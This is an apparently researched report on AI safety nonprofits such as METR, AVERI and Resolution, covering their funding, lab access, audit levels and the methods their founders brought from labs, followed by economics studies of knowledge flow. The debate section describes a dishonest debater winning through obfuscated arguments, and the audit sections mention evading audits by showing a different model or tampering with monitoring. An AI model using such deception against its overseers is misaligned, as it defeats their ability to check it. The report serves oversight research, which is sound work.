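| Money | About $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 | $7.5 million at launch, with a goal of $13 million | $160 million grant, of which $52 million is conditional |
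| Staff | About 35 | 7 at launch, with a goal of 14 | 7 founders and other early researchers, with a goal of 40 to 80 |
| Needs from labs | Unreleased models and internal information | Cooperation with pilot audits | Large amounts of model use, and possibly unreleased models |
| Money from labs or their staff | None | None from companies, some from employees | None so far, as it has one funder |

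Of the three organisations, METR depends most on the labs' cooperation, although it has the strictest rule on accepting their money. Without access, it could still test public models but not the systems that labs use internally before release. AVERI could still write standards, but it could not show that an audit works. Resolution can buy access to commercial models and use them for theoretical work, so it could keep working the longest if the labs became less cooperative.

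Sampura Research, Jain's nonprofit, is closer to AVERI in scale. Resolution's grant is about 15 times Sampura's funds and pledges combined. But an organisation can grow beyond its initial funding. ARC was a small theory group in 2021, and the team it hired Barnes to lead now raises tens of millions of dollars.

### Where a new organisation can fail

A nonprofit's research aim can fail because the labs already do the work or because only the labs can do it. Irving says in *Reflections on AISI* that some safety research is easiest to do inside a company, particularly work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the internals of the most advanced models. A nonprofit that chose such a topic could spend years on smaller models without learning whether its results apply to the most advanced ones. Theory and forecasting carry less of this risk. Evaluation is in between,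 because a lab can test its own models but cannot give an independent opinion of them.

AVERI changed direction several times before it launched, in response to a year of changes in the field. Brundage worries that if demand for audits grows and new rules set unrealistic deadlines, auditors might turn out large numbers of poor audits to make a profit. AVERI would then have helped create an industry that gives false reassurance.

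Well-known founders can raise money more easily than they once could, but much of it comes from one funder. Coefficient Giving or its predecessor has supported ARC, AVERI and Resolution. Founders it turns down can try other donors, as METR's long list of supporters shows, but few of those donors could give $160 million. Of the three organisations, Resolution depends on Coefficient Giving the most because it has no other funder yet. It hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results.

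The founders of Resolution expect a new wave of donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. This would make safety nonprofits less dependent on a single foundation, but much of their money would then come from the success of the labs. Theorists might not mind, but an evaluation organisation would have to decide whether it could accept a donation whose value depends on the company it is evaluating.

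METR now finds hiring harder than fundraising. In 2025 Barnes wrote that METR most needed excellent new researchers, and that fundraising limited its recruitment because labs kept raising pay. By 2026 METR had far more money but still could not find enough people. According to Business Standard, Barnes said the problem was talent rather than money, and METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. The $71 million METR raised is about $2 million per current employee. METR says its base salaries are competitive with those of top labs, but as a nonprofit it cannot offer shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

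METR also wants people who are unusually hard to find. The labs' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on details of how they trained the models and built the protections, so an evaluator who does not follow current lab research may miss a weak point. The labs already employ or want to hire most of the people who do follow it. AVERI has a similar difficulty, because an auditor needs to understand both the technology and how to govern it. Brundage's answer is to build teams of people who each have some of the skills, such as an accountant from an audit firm, a security tester, a researcher from a safety nonprofit and an academic.

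The scarcest people may be those who can lead a new group. Resolution warns that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one obstacle to donors putting their money to use, and that "We may contribute to this shortage by attempting to recruit the same people." Its own launch added no one to the field at first, because all seven founders were already doing alignment research outside the labs. The launch gave them more money and brought them together, but it also took experienced people out of AISI. A researcher who might have started a small nonprofit in 2027 may become a research director at Resolution instead.

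Resolution does not plan to train replacements either. It wants experienced researchers and, for now, will not hire people so early in their careers that they need a lot of mentoring. The founders admit that this may hurt younger researchers' opportunities. They suggest more posts like university postdocs, in which young researchers could pursue their own ideas, and hope that partnerships with training organisations will reduce the harm. The small grants budget could help too. None of this replaces the time senior people would have spent teaching, so the harm may only become visible in a few years, when the field needs its next group of founders. If Resolution cannot hire enough people itself, it could also lose some of the conditional $52 million.

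Choosing a legal form is usually the easiest step, but it affects the others. AVERI is a 501(c)(3), the US legal category for charities, whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. A commenter on Barnes's appeal for donations pointed out that some grant-makers give only or mainly to such organisations. A founder who chooses another form, perhaps to lobby more freely, has fewer potential funders.

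ARC Evals and Bogen's AI Governance Lab both started inside existing nonprofits, which saves time because the host already has a board, a bank account and a reputation. The arrangement can become uncomfortable when the new team grows or its needs differ from the host's. ARC's theorists could discuss most of their work openly, while its evaluators had to keep labs' secrets. When the evaluators became independent as METR, each group got its own leadership and rules.

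Founders have the least control over getting access to models. For some time after leaving ARC, METR had only informal arrangements with labs. It had tried out evaluations with OpenAI and Anthropic before they released models, but stressed that it had no formal agreements or commitments of access. Since then METR has carried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and six of its staff now have access to Anthropic's systems similar to an employee's.

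To get that far, METR had to show that it could keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name. Even so, METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers searched its public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes nothing sensitive was reached in either case. A leak of a lab's unreleased model or plans would be far worse for a small evaluator than for a lab, because labs might stop trusting the evaluator and it has no other way to get such access. Good security is expensive, which is one of Resolution's reasons for being large. Several research divisions can share protections that a nonprofit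 of five people could hardly afford.

Access also ties an evaluator to the companies it judges. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who was behind the state's new evaluator laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine, which can create a conflict of interest. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any power METR has there. The article quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

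The comparison with accountants sets a fair long-term standard, but it is hard to apply now. The accounting profession is large enough to supply auditors with no connection to the client. AI evaluation has a few hundred experienced people at most, and many of them have worked at a lab or have friends there. Excluding them all would leave independent evaluators who might not understand what they were evaluating. METR discloses these ties, which lets readers allow for them but does not remove the bias they may cause. The point about power is harder to answer, because only a law or a binding contract could force a company to keep giving a nonprofit access.

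Founders must also settle who decides what their organisation may publish. Resolution has the simplest policy, which is to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether a result could also help someone do harm. It can promise this because most of its work will not depend on a lab's secrets. If it later gets access to unreleased models, it may have to accept restrictions. Its founders say they do not know how the security required for that access would affect their plan to share research tools with other groups.

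METR had to negotiate with companies over its first Frontier Risk Report, published in 2026. It tested internal models at four labs and wrote a private report for each company. According to METR, the companies could then decide which non-public evidence it could include in the public version, but had no control over its wording or conclusions. A company can't change the conclusion by withholding the most worrying facts, but it can leave readers unable to judge whether the conclusion is right.

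In November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, according to METR, redactions removed some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. Anthropic had removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR told readers that it thought progress had roughly doubled in speed and that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but they could not check its reasoning about bottlenecks. METR was at least able to disclose that material was missing. Evaluators with less access to Anthropic have less freedom to publish. The biosafety nonprofit SecureBio needs the company's permission to publish its results at all, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

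## Which lab methods left with the people

METR, AVERI and Resolution each have a founder who worked at OpenAI, but those founders did not necessarily bring OpenAI's methods with them. Duvenaud built evaluations at Anthropic, then wrote about a different subject in Toronto. To trace what moved, it helps to separate four things a person can take from a lab: published methods, tacit knowledge, ways of organising safety work, and judgement about which problems matter.

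### What a person can carry

Published methods are the easiest to trace, but they can spread without anyone changing jobs. Even so, a former employee may apply them sooner or better than someone who never worked at the lab.

Tacit knowledge includes the memory of what went wrong. Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that when he arrived at OpenAI in the summer of 2017, Christiano and a colleague had tried and failed to train a language model on human feedback. The technique later became standard across the industry. Labs seldom write up failed attempts, so someone who remembers one can save a new group from repeating it or from giving up on a good idea too early.

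Organising safety work includes deciding who can delay a release and who reads whose messages. Irving has learned that if executives silently follow a Slack channel where junior researchers discuss their work, the discussion moves into private messages. He wants Resolution to avoid this.

Judgement about which problems matter is the hardest to trace, because it mostly affects what people choose to work on. Resolution treats it as tacit knowledge and suggests that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions.

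It is reasonable to say that a person brought a practice from a lab if the lab used it first, the person worked on it there, and the new organisation started using it when they arrived. Irving's rule about Slack channels does not meet this standard, because he has had several employers and does not say where he learned it.

Even a practice that passes may have spread through a published paper. If groups that hired nobody from the lab took it up at about the same time, the researchers' move probably made little difference. If only the people who had worked on the practice kept using it, the move probably mattered.

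### AI debate

Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. Two AI models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that said the most true and useful things. Each model learns to win. The method relies on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

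The paper illustrates a round with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the fast passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she loses. She cannot switch to Hawaii, because abandoning Alaska counts as admitting defeat. The judge only has to decide the last point in dispute, without comparing every destination or even remembering the passport.

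Debate can also check calculations far too long for the judge to do. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to about a million, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 20 splits they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

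In complexity theory, a judge who can only check finished answers can handle the class of problems called NP. In a debate with perfect players and enough rounds, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which covers every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and his co-authors called this an analogy, because real models do not play perfectly and human judges make mistakes. Their one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, which the debaters chose. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

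Irving later hired Barnes at OpenAI, where she tried debate with people as debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the background. When dishonest debaters found a way to win, she changed the rules to stop it and ran more debates. She fixed several flaws this way but got stuck on one, now known as the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater makes a long, complicated argument containing an error that neither side can find. The honest debater can only say that something must be wrong, and the opponent replies that anyone who knew of a flaw would point to it. Irving says there is still no good solution, and that other methods of scalable oversight may run into the same problem.

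Irving kept working on debate after he moved to DeepMind. In the 2018 theory, the debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might need an impossible amount of it to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which he co-wrote there, describes debates in which the honest side has a good strategy that runs within a fixed amount of computing time, whatever the opponent does.

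The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute worked on scalable oversight, and Resolution is continuing that work. It wants to prove that training with debate would make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare, given enough data and training time. It expects to prove this only under simplifying assumptions, not for real neural networks. It also wants to find out whether training can lead models to honest strategies, because debate would be useless otherwise.

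Debate counts as a method that left with its people, because OpenAI developed it, Irving worked on it there, and it was part of the research everywhere he went afterwards. But the idea also spread quickly through the published paper. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), written at DeepMind, described debate and its open questions six months after the original paper, while Irving was still at OpenAI. Researchers outside OpenAI built a mathematical model of it in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested it on language models. That paper cites public write-ups from 2020, including one on obfuscated arguments, so debate's main flaw was also public knowledge.

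Irving's moves probably mattered more for the theory. He says he did not fully understand the obfuscated arguments problem until a couple of years ago, although the write-up had been public since 2020. He is one of the inventors of debate, so outsiders may well need longer. Theory also needs someone willing to stay with it, because experiments can't yet settle the main questions. Irving says current models can manage only a couple of turns of argument before their accuracy drops sharply, whereas people can debate for hours. But nobody can say how far the theory would have got at DeepMind or elsewhere without him.

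### An argument that began at OpenAI

Irving also left with a disagreement that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had sketched out on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well when it was made larger. Irving doubted this, because none of the training examples would come from a system more capable than people.

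His time at DeepMind strengthened that doubt. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a model that answered factual questions and had learned to avoid racist answers. The team then trained it to write poetry. It still avoided racism when answering questions, but this did not carry over to the new task, and it would write "incredibly horrible poetry about racism".

Resolution's plan reflects this view. Irving thinks the labs do almost no theory because experiments have worked so well for them, and he worries that experiments on current models will miss whatever changes when models become more capable than people. He can say when the disagreement began and which lab project reinforced it, which is good evidence that he brought this judgement with him when he left. The evidence that a lab taught it to him is weaker, because he held the view before he joined DeepMind, and Amodei drew the opposite conclusion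 from the same years at OpenAI.

Irving suggests that labs may be undergoing something like evaporative cooling, in which the people who stay are those who trust good behaviour to generalise. If so, people who leave will tend to disagree with the labs about which problems matter, partly because that disagreement led them to leave. A nonprofit that hires them gets people who know the lab's methods well and are unusually sceptical of them.

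### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known method measures how much an AI model can do without help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs.

They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, all of which a computer could score. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as choosing which of four file names was a particular type of file. A nine-minute task was to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, the model had to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script to do it. One eight-hour task was to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

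METR then timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity on the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If two people succeeded in 40 and 90 minutes, the task would count as 60 minutes long. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the time instead.

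Each model tried each task about eight times. METR fitted a curve to the results using this formula:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h is the model's time horizon. The number β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is 50%.

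Models are reliable only on tasks much shorter than their time horizon. Kwa and colleagues also found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. If the ratio is five, its 80% horizon is 22 minutes and β is about 0.86, using natural logarithms. The formula then predicts that o3 would succeed about 90% of the time on a typical nine-minute task, 64% on a 56-minute task and 22% on an eight-hour task.

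GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. The horizon of the best models then doubled about every seven months until early 2025. METR's newest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), add much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Choosing what to measure still seems to depend on the tacit knowledge of people like METR's researchers.

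Other researchers have found the trend more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. When METR (2026) updated the test in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

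Very little of this method appears to have come from OpenAI. *BRIDGE* (2026), which tries to predict human task times from model results, credits Richard Ngo with the idea of measuring AI in human time and METR with making it usable. Kwa and colleagues also credit Ngo. He worked at OpenAI when he proposed the idea in 2023, but he proposed it publicly and did not move to METR. The statistics resemble methods that psychologists use to score human tests. METR did the timing and fitted the curves, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls the resulting measure "novel and interesting".

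Barnes may have brought relevant skills from the labs. METR's method combines model testing, experiments with people and forecasting, and she had done all three at OpenAI or DeepMind. But the 2025 paper has more than 20 authors, including her, and doesn't link any step to her earlier work.

OpenAI now measures its own agents in a similar way. In November 2026, its *Research acceleration* reported how often the agents completed research tasks, grouped by how many hours a person would need. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR may have influenced OpenAI's choice of measure, although expressing AI performance in hours of human work is an obvious idea once someone has published it.

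Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than forecasts based on METR's chart. Part of the gap may come from whose time each organisation counts. On a small set of METR's own coding tasks, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a three-hour task there could take one of METR's testers 15 hours or more. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier ones.

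### Safety frameworks

Safety frameworks moved in the opposite direction, from an outside group into the labs. In 2023 ARC Evals, the team that became METR, developed an early version that it called responsible scaling policies. A company that adopts one commits not to continue with a dangerous model until the right protections are in place. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

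Barnes and Christiano had both worked at OpenAI, so the idea could have started there. Barnes had helped the company develop safety targets, but no public description of them is detailed enough to compare with the later policies. The practice fails the test because no lab is known to have used it before ARC Evals proposed it.

Anthropic's acknowledgement is unusually good evidence that an outside idea changed what a lab does. But Anthropic had never employed Barnes or Christiano, so this was not reverse knowledge flow in the economists' sense. OpenAI had employed both, so its adoption might qualify. By December 2023, however, OpenAI also had a competitor's policy to respond to, and the British government had asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Any of these influences could explain OpenAI's decision.

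The labs set the thresholds in their own frameworks, and METR's staff now sometimes judge whether a lab has crossed one. After METR investigated Anthropic in autumn 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was commenting on an investigation that was not her own, compared the findings with Anthropic's framework. Mowshowitz quotes her view that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

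### AVERI's assurance levels

Two groups can both say they have "audited" a lab after doing very different amounts of checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors see more and accept fewer claims without checking them. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

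| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, some internal documents and a few key staff | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Samples of training records, decision records, past incidents and staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
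| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of all models, all training data and internal messages about safety | Deception that relies on tampered monitoring or hardware |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

A Level 1 auditor might test a model for three weeks and find no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At Level 2, auditors would repeat some of the lab's own tests and check that staff had followed the release rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for all frontier AI and Level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. Level 1 was already possible when they wrote in January 2026, and they expected Level 2 to be possible by the middle of that year. They thought Levels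 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon.

For METR's autumn investigation of Anthropic, four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones. That is close to AVERI's Level 2 in length and access, but they were studying the speed of research rather than auditing Anthropic's safety claims. AVERI's levels describe how much an auditor can know. At any level, readers of a report as heavily redacted as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) have to take much more on trust.

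It is harder to identify what the authors learned inside labs. At least four of them had worked at OpenAI: Brundage, Steven Adler, Girish Sastry and Cullen O'Keefe. The clearest statement about inside experience is still Brundage's remark to Kahn that labs write their own rules. He also said that AVERI's donors include current and former lab employees, "people who know where the bodies are buried". He gave no examples, so the remark supports his claim that some insiders want more scrutiny but does not show what they know.

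Experience inside a lab may have influenced some details of the paper's proposals. Level 2 auditors would read release checklists and records of staff concerns, then interview employees to check whether decisions follow the written policy. A former employee would know that such records exist and that practice can differ from policy, but any experienced auditor would ask for similar things. The paper's stated sources are current AI testing and industries with more mature systems of checking, and Level 4 is based partly on the verification of arms treaties.

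Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed what they called the "Volkswagen problem" in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. A lab could likewise show auditors something different from what it normally uses. Level 2 auditors would therefore check that the model they tested is the one the lab deploys.

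Brundage seems to have left OpenAI with a judgement about what was missing there rather than an auditing method. The assurance levels don't count as a method taken from a lab, because no lab used them first. His paper also recommends a waiting period for people who move in either direction between labs and audit organisations. That would make auditors more independent, but it would temporarily keep recent lab employees, who know current practice best, out of audits.

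### The cases compared

The table rates the evidence that a person's move made a difference, not how useful the practice is.

| Practice | Where it began | Who might have carried it | Evidence that the move mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic idea of debate | OpenAI, 2018 | Irving | Weak: DeepMind described it before he arrived, and others worked from the published paper |
| Theory of debate | OpenAI, 2018 | Irving | Moderate: he continued it at DeepMind and made it part of Resolution's plans |
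| Doubt that good behaviour will generalise | Discussions at OpenAI, then experience at DeepMind | Irving | Moderate: he can trace the view to both labs, but it may also have influenced his choice to work outside them |
| Time horizons | METR, using an idea Ngo had published | Barnes | Weak: her lab experience was relevant, but METR developed the method |
| Safety frameworks | ARC Evals, 2023 | Barnes and Christiano | Weak for a move out of OpenAI; strong for the idea's influence on Anthropic |
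| AI Assurance Levels | AVERI and its co-authors, drawing on other industries | Brundage | Weak for the method; moderate for the decision to work on audits |

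## What studies of moving scientists and engineers show

Case histories like Irving's rarely show what would have happened without the move. Economists and management researchers have tried to estimate this for other professions by comparing many people who changed employers with similar people who did not. The best-known studies follow chip engineers and medical scientists, whose many patents and papers make them easier to track.

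### Citations as a trace of knowledge

US patents must list the earlier patents they build on. If a company hires an engineer from a rival and its new patents then cite the rival's patents more often, the engineer probably brought some of the rival's knowledge along. If the rival's patents start citing the company's more often, knowledge may be flowing back to the engineer's former employer.

Citations are a noisy measure of how knowledge spreads. Patent examiners add many of them, so the inventor may never have seen the earlier patent. *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, 2012) refers to survey evidence that only about half of the citations between patents reflect some flow of knowledge. Scientists also cite famous papers out of courtesy or habit. Citations also miss knowledge shared in conversation, such as a former colleague's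 advice against an experiment that has already failed.

Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot*, point out that a company needs some tacit knowledge of a field to build on a patent, but they leave open whether any of that knowledge passed between the companies they studied.

A large sample averages out most random noise, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises because employers don't hire at random. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of patents by IBM's inventors, found that the quality of their work affected their chances of moving. A company that hires people whose work it already admires would probably have cited that work more even without hiring them.

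### Why the studies need matched controls

The usual remedy is to compare each person or group affected by a move with a similar one that wasn't affected. Suppose a safety researcher leaves a lab for university group A, while group B works on similar problems but has nobody from the lab. These invented figures show how often the lab's papers cite each group in the two years before and the two years after the move.

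| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, which the leaver joins | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Group B, with no leaver | 8 | 12 | +4 |

The lab's citations to group A rose from 10 to 20 after the move, while its citations to group B rose by four, perhaps because the whole subject became more popular. If citations to A would also have risen by four without the move, the move accounts for the other six, an increase of 43% over the 14 expected without it. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. Comparing A and B only after the move would put the effect at eight citations, which is too high because the lab already cited A two more times than B before the move.

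Even those six citations may not all reflect lab staff's interest in group A. The leaver might have finished three papers with former colleagues after moving, each citing group A once. Such papers are good evidence of continuing contact, but people tend to cite their own group, so a careful study would count their citations separately, which would leave three from the original six.

Six citations are also too few to rule out chance. If citations arrived independently, chance alone would typically shift the result for one pair of groups by about seven citations. About a dozen pairs would usually be enough to detect an increase of 43%, and about 30 to detect an increase of 25%. Citations tend to come in clusters, so a real study would need more pairs.

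### Knowledge that reaches the new employer

The evidence that engineers bring knowledge to a new employer is fairly strong. In *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (2003), Song, Almeida and Wu followed 28 engineers who had patented for US chip companies and later did so in South Korea or Taiwan. The engineers had 72 patents from before the move and 82 from after. The team matched each patent the engineers cited after moving with a technically similar one from the same period that the engineers had not cited. The cited patents were more likely than the uncited ones to belong to the engineers' former US employers.

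This is a small sample of people who kept inventing after they moved, and it shows only that they continued to use what they knew, not that their new colleagues learned it. The team's interviews in Korea and Taiwan suggest that the engineers played a large part in their new countries' rapid progress in chips, but many other things also contributed.

*Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), a companion paper by the same team, examined when engineers who moved from US companies to companies abroad were most likely to bring in knowledge from their former employers. This was more likely when the new employer was less tied to its own past research, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the company already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the company's core technology.

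New nonprofits such as AVERI and Resolution have no past research constraining them, so by this reasoning they should learn more from lab alumni than an established university department would. Aaronson's return to colleagues in quantum computing also fits these conditions better than Duvenaud's return to a department strong in machine learning.

Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, tested whether colleagues learn from a recruit. They counted how often the new employer cited patents the inventor had filed before changing companies, both before and after the move. They matched each patent with a control from the same technical class and year. The new employers cited the inventors' patents more than the controls even before hiring them, so earlier studies that compared only citations after the move probably overstated the effect.

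After allowing for this, Singh and Agrawal estimated that hiring an inventor raised the company's use of that person's earlier patents by about 202%. In absolute terms the rise was small, from about one citation a year for every 70 patents to one for every 25. Stricter controls, which also matched earlier citations and the inventors' careers, gave a very similar result. Singh and Agrawal still did not attribute the whole increase to hiring, because a company may recruit someone in a field it had already decided to enter.

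Almost half of the increase came from the recruits citing their own earlier work. Colleagues who had not collaborated with them accounted for only about a third. Singh and Agrawal had expected the recruits' share to shrink as colleagues picked up the ideas, but it stayed high for years.

This is a useful warning about organisations founded by lab alumni. Resolution, for example, may depend on Irving for the theory of debate for longer than its founders expect. Good evidence that a lab method has become established in a new organisation would be that people who never worked at the lab use it, preferably after the person who brought it has left.

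### Knowledge that flows back to the old employer

Whether knowledge flows back to the place a person left is harder to establish. In *Gone but not forgotten*, Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006) studied patents that inventors applied for after moving. They estimated that about 50% more knowledge flowed back to the inventor's old location than if the inventor had never lived there. Much of this went through the inventor's former institution. They attribute it to friendships formed at work rather than to a company system for managing knowledge.

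The effect was nearly twice as large between fields as within a field. Specialists learn about work in their own field through conferences and journals, but someone in another field may hear about it only because they know the person who did it. Lab engineers will probably see an important paper on alignment whoever wrote it. They are more likely to miss one on economics or law, so a former colleague who moves into those subjects may be a more useful contact.

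Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale measured knowledge flows to places, while Corredoira and Rosenkopf measured them between employers. Corredoira and Rosenkopf used about 42,000 patents from 154 companies that designed or made semiconductors. They identified 450 moves by inventors between these companies from 1980 to 1994, and 99 of the companies lost at least one inventor to another in the sample. For each pair of companies, they counted how often one cited the other's patents each year.

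They used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, rather than matching each pair with a control. The other factors included alliances between the two companies, hiring in the opposite direction, the similarity of their technology, the number of patents each had, and citations in the previous year. Controlling for hiring is especially important because it helps separate knowledge that came back through contact or attention from knowledge that a new employee brought.

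A company that lost an inventor to a distant company cited the new employer's patents about 25% more over the next five years. When the two companies were in the same metropolitan area, or in the same foreign country, the move had no significant effect on citations. Neighbouring companies already cited each other more than distant ones did, and Corredoira and Rosenkopf argue that one more personal connection added little because neighbours had many other links, such as shared suppliers, meetings and acquaintances.

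The 25% figure comes from their preferred model. They also tried three models that came closer to comparing each pair of companies with itself over time. Losing an inventor still had a significant positive effect in two of the three, but the difference between near and distant companies was not significant at the 5% level in any of them. The alternative models also had weaknesses, so they don't refute the main result, but the finding about distance is less secure than the finding that some knowledge flows back.

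Corredoira and Rosenkopf suggest two ways engineers could learn from a former colleague's new employer. The engineers may keep talking to the colleague, or they may pay more attention to the new employer and read its patents, which were public all along. The researchers cannot separate the two explanations with their data.

### Medical scientists who changed universities

The study by Azoulay and colleagues has the most careful matching. They followed 9,483 leading US life scientists, of whom 2,894 moved at least 50 miles to another academic institution between 1975 and 2004. They took the move dates from CVs and other biographical records instead of guessing them from publications. They compared papers that the movers had written before leaving with matched papers by scientists who stayed. The papers in each pair came from the same journal and year, had a similar number of authors, and had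 been cited a similar number of times before the move.

The two papers in one pair, for example, appeared in the journal *Cell* in 1981. By 1985 one had 73 citations and the other 67. Masayasu Nomura, a senior author of one of them, moved from Wisconsin to California in 1986. Such close matches are hard to find, and the team found them for only about a quarter of the movers' papers.

Papers published before a scientist moves are useful because the move cannot change their quality, so any later rise or fall in their citations must have another cause. The table shows the average change in citations per year for each paper or patent, relative to its control.

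| Type of citation | At the old location | At the new location |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing papers | No clear change | +0.069 |
| Patents citing papers | −0.026 | No clear change |
| Patents citing patents | −0.121 | +0.041 |

Academics at the old location kept citing the scientists' papers as before, while those at the new location cited them more, by about 50% according to MIT News. The increase was more than three times as large for papers from 1995 or later as for older ones, so the internet does not seem to have made having the author nearby any less useful.

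Patents, most of which come from companies, show a different pattern. Inventors near the old university cited the scientists' patents less after they left, and the decline was still growing 10 years later. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that companies need to talk to a scientist face to face to turn a discovery into a product. But citations had begun to fall almost four years before the move, so some scientists may have left because local companies were already losing interest in their work.

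The result about old papers shows that former neighbours remember the work a scientist did before leaving. Reverse knowledge flow depends on whether they also follow the scientist's later work. Azoulay and colleagues compared papers written after a move with papers by similar scientists who had not moved. The movers' papers got slightly fewer citations at the old location, by less than one citation a year per paper. The team treats this result with caution, because scientists may move when their interests drift away from those of their colleagues.

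This can be consistent with the 50% increase in *Gone but not forgotten* because the two studies use different comparisons. Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale compared a place's former residents with people who had never lived there, while Azoulay and colleagues compared scientists who moved with scientists who stayed. People can learn more easily from someone who has left than from a stranger, but less easily than from a colleague who stayed. By analogy, a lab that loses a safety researcher to a university may learn more from that university than before, but less from the researcher than if they had stayed.

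### Academics who have worked in industry

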